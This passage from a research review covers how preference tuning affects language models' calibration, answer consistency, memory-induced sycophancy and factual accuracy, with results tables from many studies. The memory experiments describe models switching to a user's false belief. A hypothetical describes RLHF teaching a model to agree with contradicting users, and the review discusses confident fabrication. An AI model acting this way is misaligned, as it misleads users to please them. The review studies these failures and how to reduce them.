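For each reward model, the correction brought the average penalty for hedging a right answer to within four points of zero. The models still scored the plain wording higher when they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, but now usually scored the hedge higher when they had ranked the two incorrectly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

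A similar correction for labels of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence was less reliable. In one reward model, removing the direction completely raised the correlation between the label the model favored and whether it had picked the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39, but in another it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The second model's preferences among confidence labels evidently contained useful information, some of which the correction removed. Removing half of the direction (α = 0.5) left that model's correlation at 0.35, so developers would have to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model.

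### AI judges

AI judges are general-purpose language models, which developers also use to rank finished assistants. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them in two ways. In one test, the judge received a reference answer and decided whether GPT-4's answer to a question was correct. In the other, it chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. The table shows how often the judges recognized right answers, with and without an added hedge:

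| Judge | Accepted right answer, plain | Accepted right answer, hedged | Chose right over wrong, both plain | Chose right over wrong, right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

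Stronger judges were usually less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many hedged answers that matched the reference. Some of these rejections were partly defensible because the hedges were so strong. For example, a judge could read "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…" as declining to answer.

The study's most striking result comes from comparing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time when both models' answers were worded plainly, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers without changing the content. The only judge in this comparison was Llama 3 70B, which was more sensitive to hedges than GPT-4o was when judging pairs of responses. A stronger judge might well have changed its verdicts less often. No one appears to have published a repeat with current judges, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the judges developers use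 today.

Human judges in the same study, who also had reference answers, were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Hedges can therefore have little effect on people who have the correct answer. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues had to find the facts themselves, as raters who produce preference data often must.

### Does the bias reach the tuned model?

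An audit can show that a scorer is biased against doubt, but not that training on its scores makes a model overconfident. Zhou and colleagues found suggestive evidence of that effect in three models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and the SFT-only model hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite. A stronger test is to change the scorer, retrain the model and compare the results.

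Leng and colleagues did this with two changes to RLHF. One corrects the reward model by training it further on answers with attached confidence scores, using the loss

loss = −ln σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − ln σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R(better, high) is the reward for the better answer with a high confidence score, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. This loss falls when the reward model favors high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. After this training, the Llama 3 8B reward model favored high confidence on 38% of worse answers, down from 94%, and was about as good as before at telling better answers from worse ones.

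The other change leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the assistant's answer, computes the reward r for what remains, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 0. An answer with a reward of 1 gets 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. An answer with a reward of −1 gets −1.8 at 90% confidence and −0.2 at 10%. High confidence raises the reward only for above-average answers. But the adjustment is not a proper scoring rule, because it is linear in s and so the model always gets the most reward by stating either the lowest or the highest confidence.

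The researchers applied both methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after SFT. They also ran ordinary RLHF, once without asking for confidence during training and once with a share of the prompts asking for it. The figures below are averages over six question sets, which the models answered both directly and with written reasoning:

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
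|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 0.560 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.355 | 0.562 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 0.548 | 59.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF, with confidence prompts | 0.403 | 0.522 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 0.545 | 59.6% |
| Corrected reward model | 0.315 | 0.564 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 0.559 | 59.6% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.271 | 0.558 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.568 | 59.7% |

ECE rose after ordinary RLHF in only 11 of Leng and colleagues' 24 comparisons, although they say that this training worsened calibration. On average, ECE fell for Llama and did not change for Mistral. A likely reason is that the prompts in ordinary RLHF did not include a request for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to favor. When the training prompts did include this request, Llama's ECE rose and its AUROC fell close to 0.5, the level of guessing, while Mistral changed little.

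The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that asked for confidence but used different reward models. Correcting the reward model lowered ECE from 0.403 to 0.315 for Llama and from 0.373 to 0.299 for Mistral, without reducing average accuracy. General answer quality did not fall either. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Llama scored 8.05 with the corrected reward model and 8.00 with ordinary RLHF, while Mistral scored 7.95 and 7.84. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can affect the confidence a tuned model states.

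The remedy mostly reduced general overconfidence. AUROC stayed near 0.56, so the confidence scores still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A DPO version of the corrected loss did better on Mistral, raising AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63 and lowering ECE from 0.362 to 0.224. A control model trained on the same pairs without confidence scores achieved more than half of that ECE reduction, but its AUROC reached only 0.57.

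Training with a biased reward model doesn't always make a language model more confident. In a study by an overlapping team, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork reward model whose accuracy had fallen 27.1 points on hedged answers. Plain RLHF left Llama's stated confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. However, this Llama model was already a released assistant and may have been overconfident before this training.

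The model's stated confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for long answers to correct a different bias. The answers became shorter as intended, but the model also got fewer trivia questions right. They explain this as optimization moving from one flaw in the reward to another. They also prove that testing a scorer on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or only redirected training toward another one. To find out, developers have to examine the answers a model produces after training with the corrected scorer. Fein and colleagues didn't do this for their correction, so its effect on a tuned model is still unknown.

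### Is the fault built into preference tuning?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that confident fabrication is a structural result of RLHF. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about making an impression. According to DeVilling, RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which shows whether a statement is true, so training does not give a model an incentive to be accurate, and the model can produce bullshit without intending to deceive.

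DeVilling adds that well-calibrated probabilities alone wouldn't fix this, because a model can still write "The answer is X" every time, however unsure it is. People in the experiment relied on plain openings about as often as on emphatic ones, which supports this.

Preference tuning rewards truth, but only as far as raters and reward models can detect it, and it often rewards confident wording as well. In ratings collected by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors lowered an answer's score, though not by much. Good reward models score right answers above wrong ones much more often than chance, and in comparisons by Leng and colleagues, ordinary RLHF raised average accuracy.

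Developers can change the reward, and the retraining experiments show that this reduces overconfidence. DeVilling also proposes changing it, by collecting preferences that reward appropriate doubt and training raters to penalize unjustified claims. It is less clear whether preferences can correct overconfidence without any check of the facts. The methods of Leng and colleagues use no answer key and teach a model to sound confident when raters would probably like its answer. If raters prefer a well-written answer with a wrong date, the corrected reward model will learn to favor high confidence in that answer.

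Such a correction therefore inherits the raters' mistakes, and crowdworkers missed factual errors most often in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters who have an incentive to be careful, or combining several people's judgments. When a question has a known answer, developers can also avoid the problem by rewarding confidence based on whether the answer is right.

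## Repeated-question experiments: whether a model gives the same answer twice

Someone who asks an assistant when the Forth Bridge opened may get a different year when they ask again a few days later. The software may have picked different tokens at random, or the servers may have rounded their arithmetic differently. The person may have reworded the question or asked it late in a long conversation. The assistant may have stored something about the person or found different web pages, or the developer may have updated the model. Preference tuning can change how a model responds to most of these factors, but it cannot change how servers round. Experiments therefore have to vary one of these factors at a time.

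### How often two sessions should agree

Suppose a model asked for a year answers 1890 with probability 60%, 1889 with probability 25% and 1964 with probability 15%. The chance that two sessions give the same year is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%. If tuning sharpens the probabilities to 95%, 3% and 2%, agreement rises to about 90%, whether or not the most likely answer is correct.

If the original probabilities are well calibrated across many such questions, a single sampled answer is right 44.5% of the time, as often as two sessions agree, because both rates equal the sum of the squared probabilities. Sharpening raises accuracy to 58%, but the most likely answer is still right only 60% of the time. Agreement is now 32 points higher than accuracy, so a user who asks twice to double-check will usually get the same answer, which is little evidence that it is correct.

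If a model samples each answer in proportion to its confidence in that answer, its responses to a repeated question will vary when it is unsure. Training it to stop varying also removes a sign of its uncertainty. To give stable answers without hiding doubt, the model has to give its most likely answer every time and state its confidence separately, for example "1890, but I'm only about 60% sure".

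Preference data contain no direct signal about agreement across prompts. Each comparison involves two answers to one prompt, and both the DPO loss and the RLHF reward depend on one prompt at a time. A rater who sees only one of the prompts "When did the Forth Bridge open?" and "What is the Forth Bridge's opening year?" can't judge whether the model gives the same year to both. If raters prefer the better-written answer, and that answer says 1890 in the first comparison and 1889 in the second, training reduces the loss on both by teaching the model to contradict itself. Preference tuning can still improve agreement indirectly, by making the answers to each prompt less varied or, where raters reward the truth, by making the model more likely to answer both prompts correctly.

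### Identical questions

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to isolate, because testers can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the same instructions repeatedly on tasks such as writing code and solving grade-school math problems. They measured unreliability as the gap between a model's 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction, on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction in one message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. For GPT-4o mini, the gap fell from 16.0 to 6.8.

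In principle, repeated answers at temperature zero should not differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) investigates the differences that remain. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so 80 different texts need not mean 80 different sets of facts. The lab did not count how many of the later differences changed a factual claim.

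The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it doesn't store enough digits to keep the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token.

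Thinking Machines Lab used the same order of addition for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical, but generation was slower. With a smaller model, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown can be much larger. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured reductions of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server produces per second. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, all eleven slowed down and output fell by 56%. It suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

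Zhao and colleagues found a more efficient method. Most standard operations give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the batch size is fixed. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while generating the answers. It produced 15% to 324% more output than servers that fix the order of addition. If the overhead keeps falling, companies may offer deterministic answers more widely.

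However, Zhao and colleagues limit the guarantee to the same model on the same hardware and software. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the arithmetic is only part of the problem, since the software that schedules requests and stores earlier computations can also change what the model receives. Even a perfect guarantee applies only to identical input, and it makes errors as repeatable as correct answers. If the server samples with a fixed random seed, and that seed selects 1889 from the probabilities above, every later session with the same input will give 1889.

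### Reworded questions

Few people type a question identically twice. Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that the language models of the time often answered reworded factual questions inconsistently. A much larger test of recent models is Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword questions from four benchmarks, discarded versions that overlapped too much with the original or failed two automatic checks of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models at temperature zero. Human annotators agreed that between 92% and 98% of the rewordings they checked asked exactly the same thing. GPT-4.1's results were:

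| Question set | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority result over all wordings | Original result differs from the majority | Result varies between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 5% | 8% |

On SimpleQA, rewording changed the result on nearly a third of the questions, but the two accuracy figures are almost identical because right answers became wrong about as often as wrong ones became right. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones and those that wrote out their reasoning first were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

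For factual questions, the figures probably understate inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues labeled each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, so a model that gives two different wrong answers, such as 1889 for one wording and 1964 for another, counts as consistent. But a few of the changes might have happened without any rewording, because temperature zero doesn't remove rounding differences. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counts the distinct answers that models selected across rewordings and finds more than one on 15% to 30% of questions, which is broadly in line with Faghih and colleagues' results.

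Models often got a question right in at least one wording after missing the original. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the model knows the answer but retrieves it unreliably. They may be right, but guessing produces the same pattern. A model that chooses at random between 1889 and 1890 will be right at least once in five wordings 97% of the time. The share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording is therefore only an upper limit on the share it knows.

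### Earlier conversation, retrieved pages and updates

A conversation changes the input far more than a rewording does. In their main experiment, Laban and Hayashi divided 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one mathematics problem, the user first asked how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave the number of snowballs he wanted, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. The researchers ran ten conversations for each instruction with each of 15 models, more than 200,000 simulations in all.

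When an instruction was split across several messages, average scores fell by 39% compared with giving it in one message. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Rewording explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces together in one message kept 95% of their original scores. Random sampling also explains little of it, because GPT-4o's gap remained around 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero, more than ten times its gap with a single message.

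Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier attempts. When the user repeated all the information at the end, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it got everything in a single message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. The two explanations overlap, since a model that guesses at missing details is also guessing at the user's intent.

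These tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and writing from supplied data, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) comes closer, testing ten models on questions answered both from memory and with retrieved documents. Without retrieval, spreading a question over several messages lowered the models' best scores but left unreliability unchanged. With retrieval, the best scores held up, but unreliability rose in all ten models, by between 5.1 and 7.8 points, probably because a search based on half a question sometimes finds the wrong documents.

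The effect of a model update is harder to isolate from outside, because a developer can change the model, its instructions and the serving software together. A tester would have to ask each question many times just before an update, to learn how much the answers normally vary, and many times again just after it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) takes useful precautions by recording release and testing dates for ten models and starting a new conversation, with memory cleared, for every question. The new conversations rule out earlier conversation as a cause of different answers, but sampling can still cause them, and only repetition can measure its effect. Tests that follow live products over time, such as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact's daily questioning of chatbots, measure the combined effect of every source of change.

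### What an assistant remembers about the user

Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. These stored facts are a new reason why two people, or one person in two different months, can get different answers to the same question. They can also prolong the effects of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, because a mistaken belief that the user mentioned once can influence an answer weeks later. Earlier work, including that of Sharma and colleagues, mostly measured sycophancy within short exchanges, where the user states an opinion and the model responds.

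*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on each factual question with and without a misleading memory placed before it. For a question about whether the Great Wall is visible from space, the memory might say that the user's school taught that it is. Accuracy fell with the memory in all three models tested. It fell furthest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%, while the share of its answers that matched the false memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

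Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, used complete memory systems instead of a single inserted sentence. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant, passed them through one of three commercial memory products, and then asked the related question. They used difficult science and medical questions as well as moral dilemmas on which most people agree. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy, and how often it switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history:

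| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science accuracy | Science switches | Moral accuracy | Moral switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

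The first row shows the model's ordinary variation between runs, about 1%. Compared with that, memory had a small effect on scientific answers and a very large one on moral judgments. The effect on scientific answers was smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's steep drop in accuracy on factual questions, perhaps because the models or the questions differed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered barely half the questions correctly to begin with, and a user's claim more easily changes a model's answer when the model has learned the fact poorly. Both experiments used memories chosen to mislead, so neither can show how often memory misleads models in ordinary use.

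The full conversation did much less harm than a short summary of it. Bensal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the step that extracts memories, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the switching rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the memory, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy. Much of this inconsistency therefore comes from the software around the model, and developers can fix it without retraining.

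*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. In its experiment, small language models played students and learned facts from larger models, and students of personalized teachers scored 10.5% lower on average. But the researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain in detail, step by step, and the personalized ones to answer concisely from the chat history. They had also picked questions that resembled the history but couldn't be answered from it. Those instructions could account for much of the difference. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that a preference for short answers can itself cause errors, because it can cut out reasoning steps that a model needs.

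Preference tuning could easily teach a model to be sycophantic. Suppose one user says a bridge opened in 1889, another says 1890, and raters slightly favor whichever answer agrees with the user. The optimal policy under RLHF exaggerates slight preferences, so the tuned model could agree with both users most of the time, contradicting itself while fully meeting its training objective on each prompt. The memory experiments don't test whether this happened, because they compare released models with and without memories rather than models before and after tuning.

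Newer models seem to be improving in tone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks replies for several undesirable behaviors, finds that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used a flattering tone far more often in continued conversations than in opening replies. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, ranks almost as well on continued conversations as on opening replies. However, a model could stop using a flattering tone and still change its factual answers to please someone.

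### Using disagreement to detect doubt

If a model's answers vary when it is uncertain, that variation can reveal the uncertainty. The simplest way to use it is majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common. With the calibrated model from the start of this section, a large enough vote always returns the leading answer, which raises accuracy from 44.5% to 60% and makes sessions agree. The leading answer's share of the vote is also 60%, so it is an accurate measure of confidence. After sharpening, the vote still returns the leading answer and is right 60% of the time, but the vote share rises to 95%, which overstates that accuracy.

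Taking a majority vote across different wordings of a question helps only when the right answer gets the most votes. On the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K, the majority answer beat the average single wording by between 2 and 5 points for all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested. On SimpleQA, where no model was right on more than about 38% of questions, the majority result beat that average only for GPT-4.1. Part of the reason is that the SimpleQA vote counted all wrong answers together, whereas a vote between the actual answers could still pick the right one if the wrong ones were scattered. The majority result was more accurate than the original wording in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark.

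Faghih and colleagues also had models reword each question before answering it, and report that six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right. The gain often came from more guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, its score would fall from −30 to −56. GPT-4o was the only model to get fewer questions right, but it also made fewer errors, so its score would rise from −5 to about −1.

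Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary in meaning. Like the confidence measure of Nakkiran and colleagues, it groups sampled answers by meaning, but it uses every group's share instead of only the largest. A second model usually does the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other. The entropy is −Σ p × ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

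If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero. If the answers split 60%, 25% and 15% among three meanings, it is 0.94, and if they split 95%, 3% and 2%, it is 0.23. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to longer texts. It samples more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original against them, on the assumption that a model is unlikely to invent the same detail repeatedly.

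The grouping step can also cause errors. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual method sorts answers one at a time, so the groups can depend on the order, and one mistaken judgment of meaning can split or merge them. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other would put two true answers in separate groups and count the difference as uncertainty. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, and report more stable estimates with only a few samples.

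Better grouping can't help with errors that a model repeats, such as misconceptions it has learned firmly. If a model wrongly answers 1889 every time, the vote is unanimous, the semantic entropy is zero, and SelfCheckGPT finds support for the date in every sample. These methods can still catch inventions that change from run to run, like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

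Sharpening moves errors from the first kind to the second. Suppose a system samples two answers and abstains if they disagree, much like the remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested. The outcomes for the earlier example, as shares of all questions and with the leading answer still right 60% of the time, are:

| | Sampled at 60%, 25%, 15% | Sharpened to 95%, 3%, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without the check | 55.5% | 42% |
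| Wrong answers that pass the check | 21% | 36% |
| Right answers that pass the check | 23.5% | 54% |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 10% |

Before sharpening, the check removes more than half of the errors but also discards nearly half of the right answers. After sharpening, it removes only about one error in seven. Preference tuning that makes a model more consistent can therefore make it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes with checks like this one.

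Testers can try to expose an error that a model repeats by changing more than the random seed. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares repeated sampling with rewording the question, changing its context, and asking the model how sure it is. An error that depends on a particular wording may disappear when testers reword the question. An error that appears throughout the training data will probably persist through all of these changes, and only an outside source can expose it.

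### Training for consistency

Consistency training adds a comparison across prompts, which preference data lack. Developers pair two inputs that should lead to the same answer and train the model to respond alike to both. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) applied this to instructions split across several messages. One copy of the model sees all the information in a single message, and another copy is trained to match its behavior after receiving the same information over several messages. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance when the information was split, and kept most of their single-message ability.

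This works well when the teacher's answer is good, as it often is when a model sees a whole problem at once. On a factual question, seeing everything at once may not make the answer more accurate. If the model answers 1889 when asked directly, the training teaches it to answer 1889 in conversation, even where it would otherwise have said 1890. Both prompts in a pair must also have the same correct answer. In a conversation about the road bridge, the correct answer is 1964, and a model that has learned to ignore context would get it wrong.

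Preference-tuning methods that treat agreement among a model's own answers as a sign of truth, such as Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization, can also reinforce misconceptions. Rewarding agreement makes the model more accurate and more consistent when its most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, it strengthens the error and suppresses the occasional correct answer that might have revealed it.

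## Training experiments aimed at factual accuracy

Preference tuning rewards accurate answers only to the extent that the preferences favor them. Several research groups have therefore changed the preferences or the reward so that training favors the more accurate answer. Their experiments also show how ordinary tuning can make a model produce more factual errors, even when every training answer is true.

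### True answers that the model didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it worse at recalling old ones. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They had the model answer each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened with 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

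The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and their presence did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the more of them there were, the worse it did on the test. A simple equation fits the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

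If half the training examples are facts the model doesn't already know, it should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and 36.4% after learning everything. When all the training examples were unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

The harm was smaller on kinds of question that the training data didn't include, but it was still present. For example, learning where a town is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later reported that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts, much like the borrowed facts that Ren and Sutherland measured during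 SFT.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. In a set where half the facts were unknown, the model trained with this change answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Across all test questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. The change also stopped longer training from lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

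This evidence is strong but covers only short answers from one base model after SFT. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that DPO could have the same effect if its preferred answers contain new facts, but they didn't test this.

### Longer answers with more errors

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, did test it, on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They measured accuracy with FActScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each in Wikipedia, and reports the share that the evidence supports:

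factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, doesn't account for what the answer leaves out, so it needs to be read alongside the number of correct claims. For example, "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge near Edinburgh that opened in 1889" has a precision of 67%, because two of its three claims are true (the bridge opened in 1890). "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge" has a precision of 100% but makes only one claim.

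In a pilot study, the researchers had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The passages raised precision from 39% to 55%, but SFT on the biographies written with them produced a less precise model (35.7%) than SFT on those written without them (37.9%). The difference was much larger with DPO. Precision fell to 23.5% when the preferred biography was written with passages and the rejected one without. It rose to 41.6% when both were written without passages and the researchers used FActScore to choose the better one.

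So training on more accurate answers produced less accurate models. As in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the most likely explanation is that the model learned to write details it had no information about. The pairs in the failed DPO run probably made this worse, because a model can learn to write in as much detail as the preferred biographies without learning the facts in them.

Lin and colleagues then turned to general assistant training with Llama 2 70B. The baseline was SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, followed by DPO on pairs that the model itself had ranked for helpfulness. Their own method, FLAME, changes both stages:

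1. The model sorts the instructions into those that need factual answers, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.
2. For SFT on factual instructions, answers sampled from the base model replace the human ones, so that the training data contain fewer unfamiliar facts. Other instructions keep their human answers.
3. For DPO, the usual helpfulness pairs remain, and the researchers add about 4,200 pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher share of supported claims. They drop any pair whose two answers differ too much in helpfulness.

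The table shows the results on biographies. The last column shows how often each model's answers to general instructions beat those of the baseline with helpfulness DPO.

| Llama 2 70B | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Wins against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | not tested |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
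| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for factuality only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

DPO for helpfulness made the biographies about 22% longer and added more than two wrong claims for every correct one. It also increased the number of wrong claims on two other sets of factual instructions, but the share of claims that were correct rose from 38.6% to 41.6% in one set and fell slightly in the other. These results may help explain why DPO did well in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, whose judge gave credit for completeness as well as accuracy.

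DPO for factuality alone removed errors mainly by making the model claim less, and it made the model less helpful. FLAME kept the correct claims and removed nearly a fifth of the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues found that it did this partly by writing less about obscure people while still writing at length about well-known ones. None of the tuned models matched the base model's precision, though all of them made more correct claims than it did.

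The benefit did not extend to short answers. FLAME made no clear difference on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and scores fell by 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.1 points on GSM8K.

### Preferring claims that the model repeats

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, who also wrote the 2023 paper on stated confidence, had already used DPO for factuality that year. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways they ranked a model's answers. One checks each claim against retrieved documents. In the other, which needs no documents, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?", and the model being trained answers it about 20 times to show how confident it is. Answers whose claims get high scores become the preferred ones. Lin and colleagues consider their own factuality-only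 DPO similar to this approach, so the loss of helpfulness in the table probably applies to Tian and Mitchell's method too.

Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO) adapts the method without documents so that it needs less compute. It samples 30 answers to each question, treats every sentence as a claim, and groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains a point for each sentence whose group contains at least two sentences and loses a point for each sentence that stands alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. For example, if most answers say that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and only one says that it took 19 years to build, the 19-year claim lowers that answer's score. Scoring takes about 3 seconds per question, compared with 23 minutes for a method that has GPT-4 extract and check each claim.

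Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3 Mini on about 2,100 questions from LongFact, a set that asks for long factual answers, and also tested them on biographies. Multiplying precision by the average number of claims gives a rough count of how many were supported:

| Model and test | Precision before → after | Supported claims before → after | Unsupported claims before → after |
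|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

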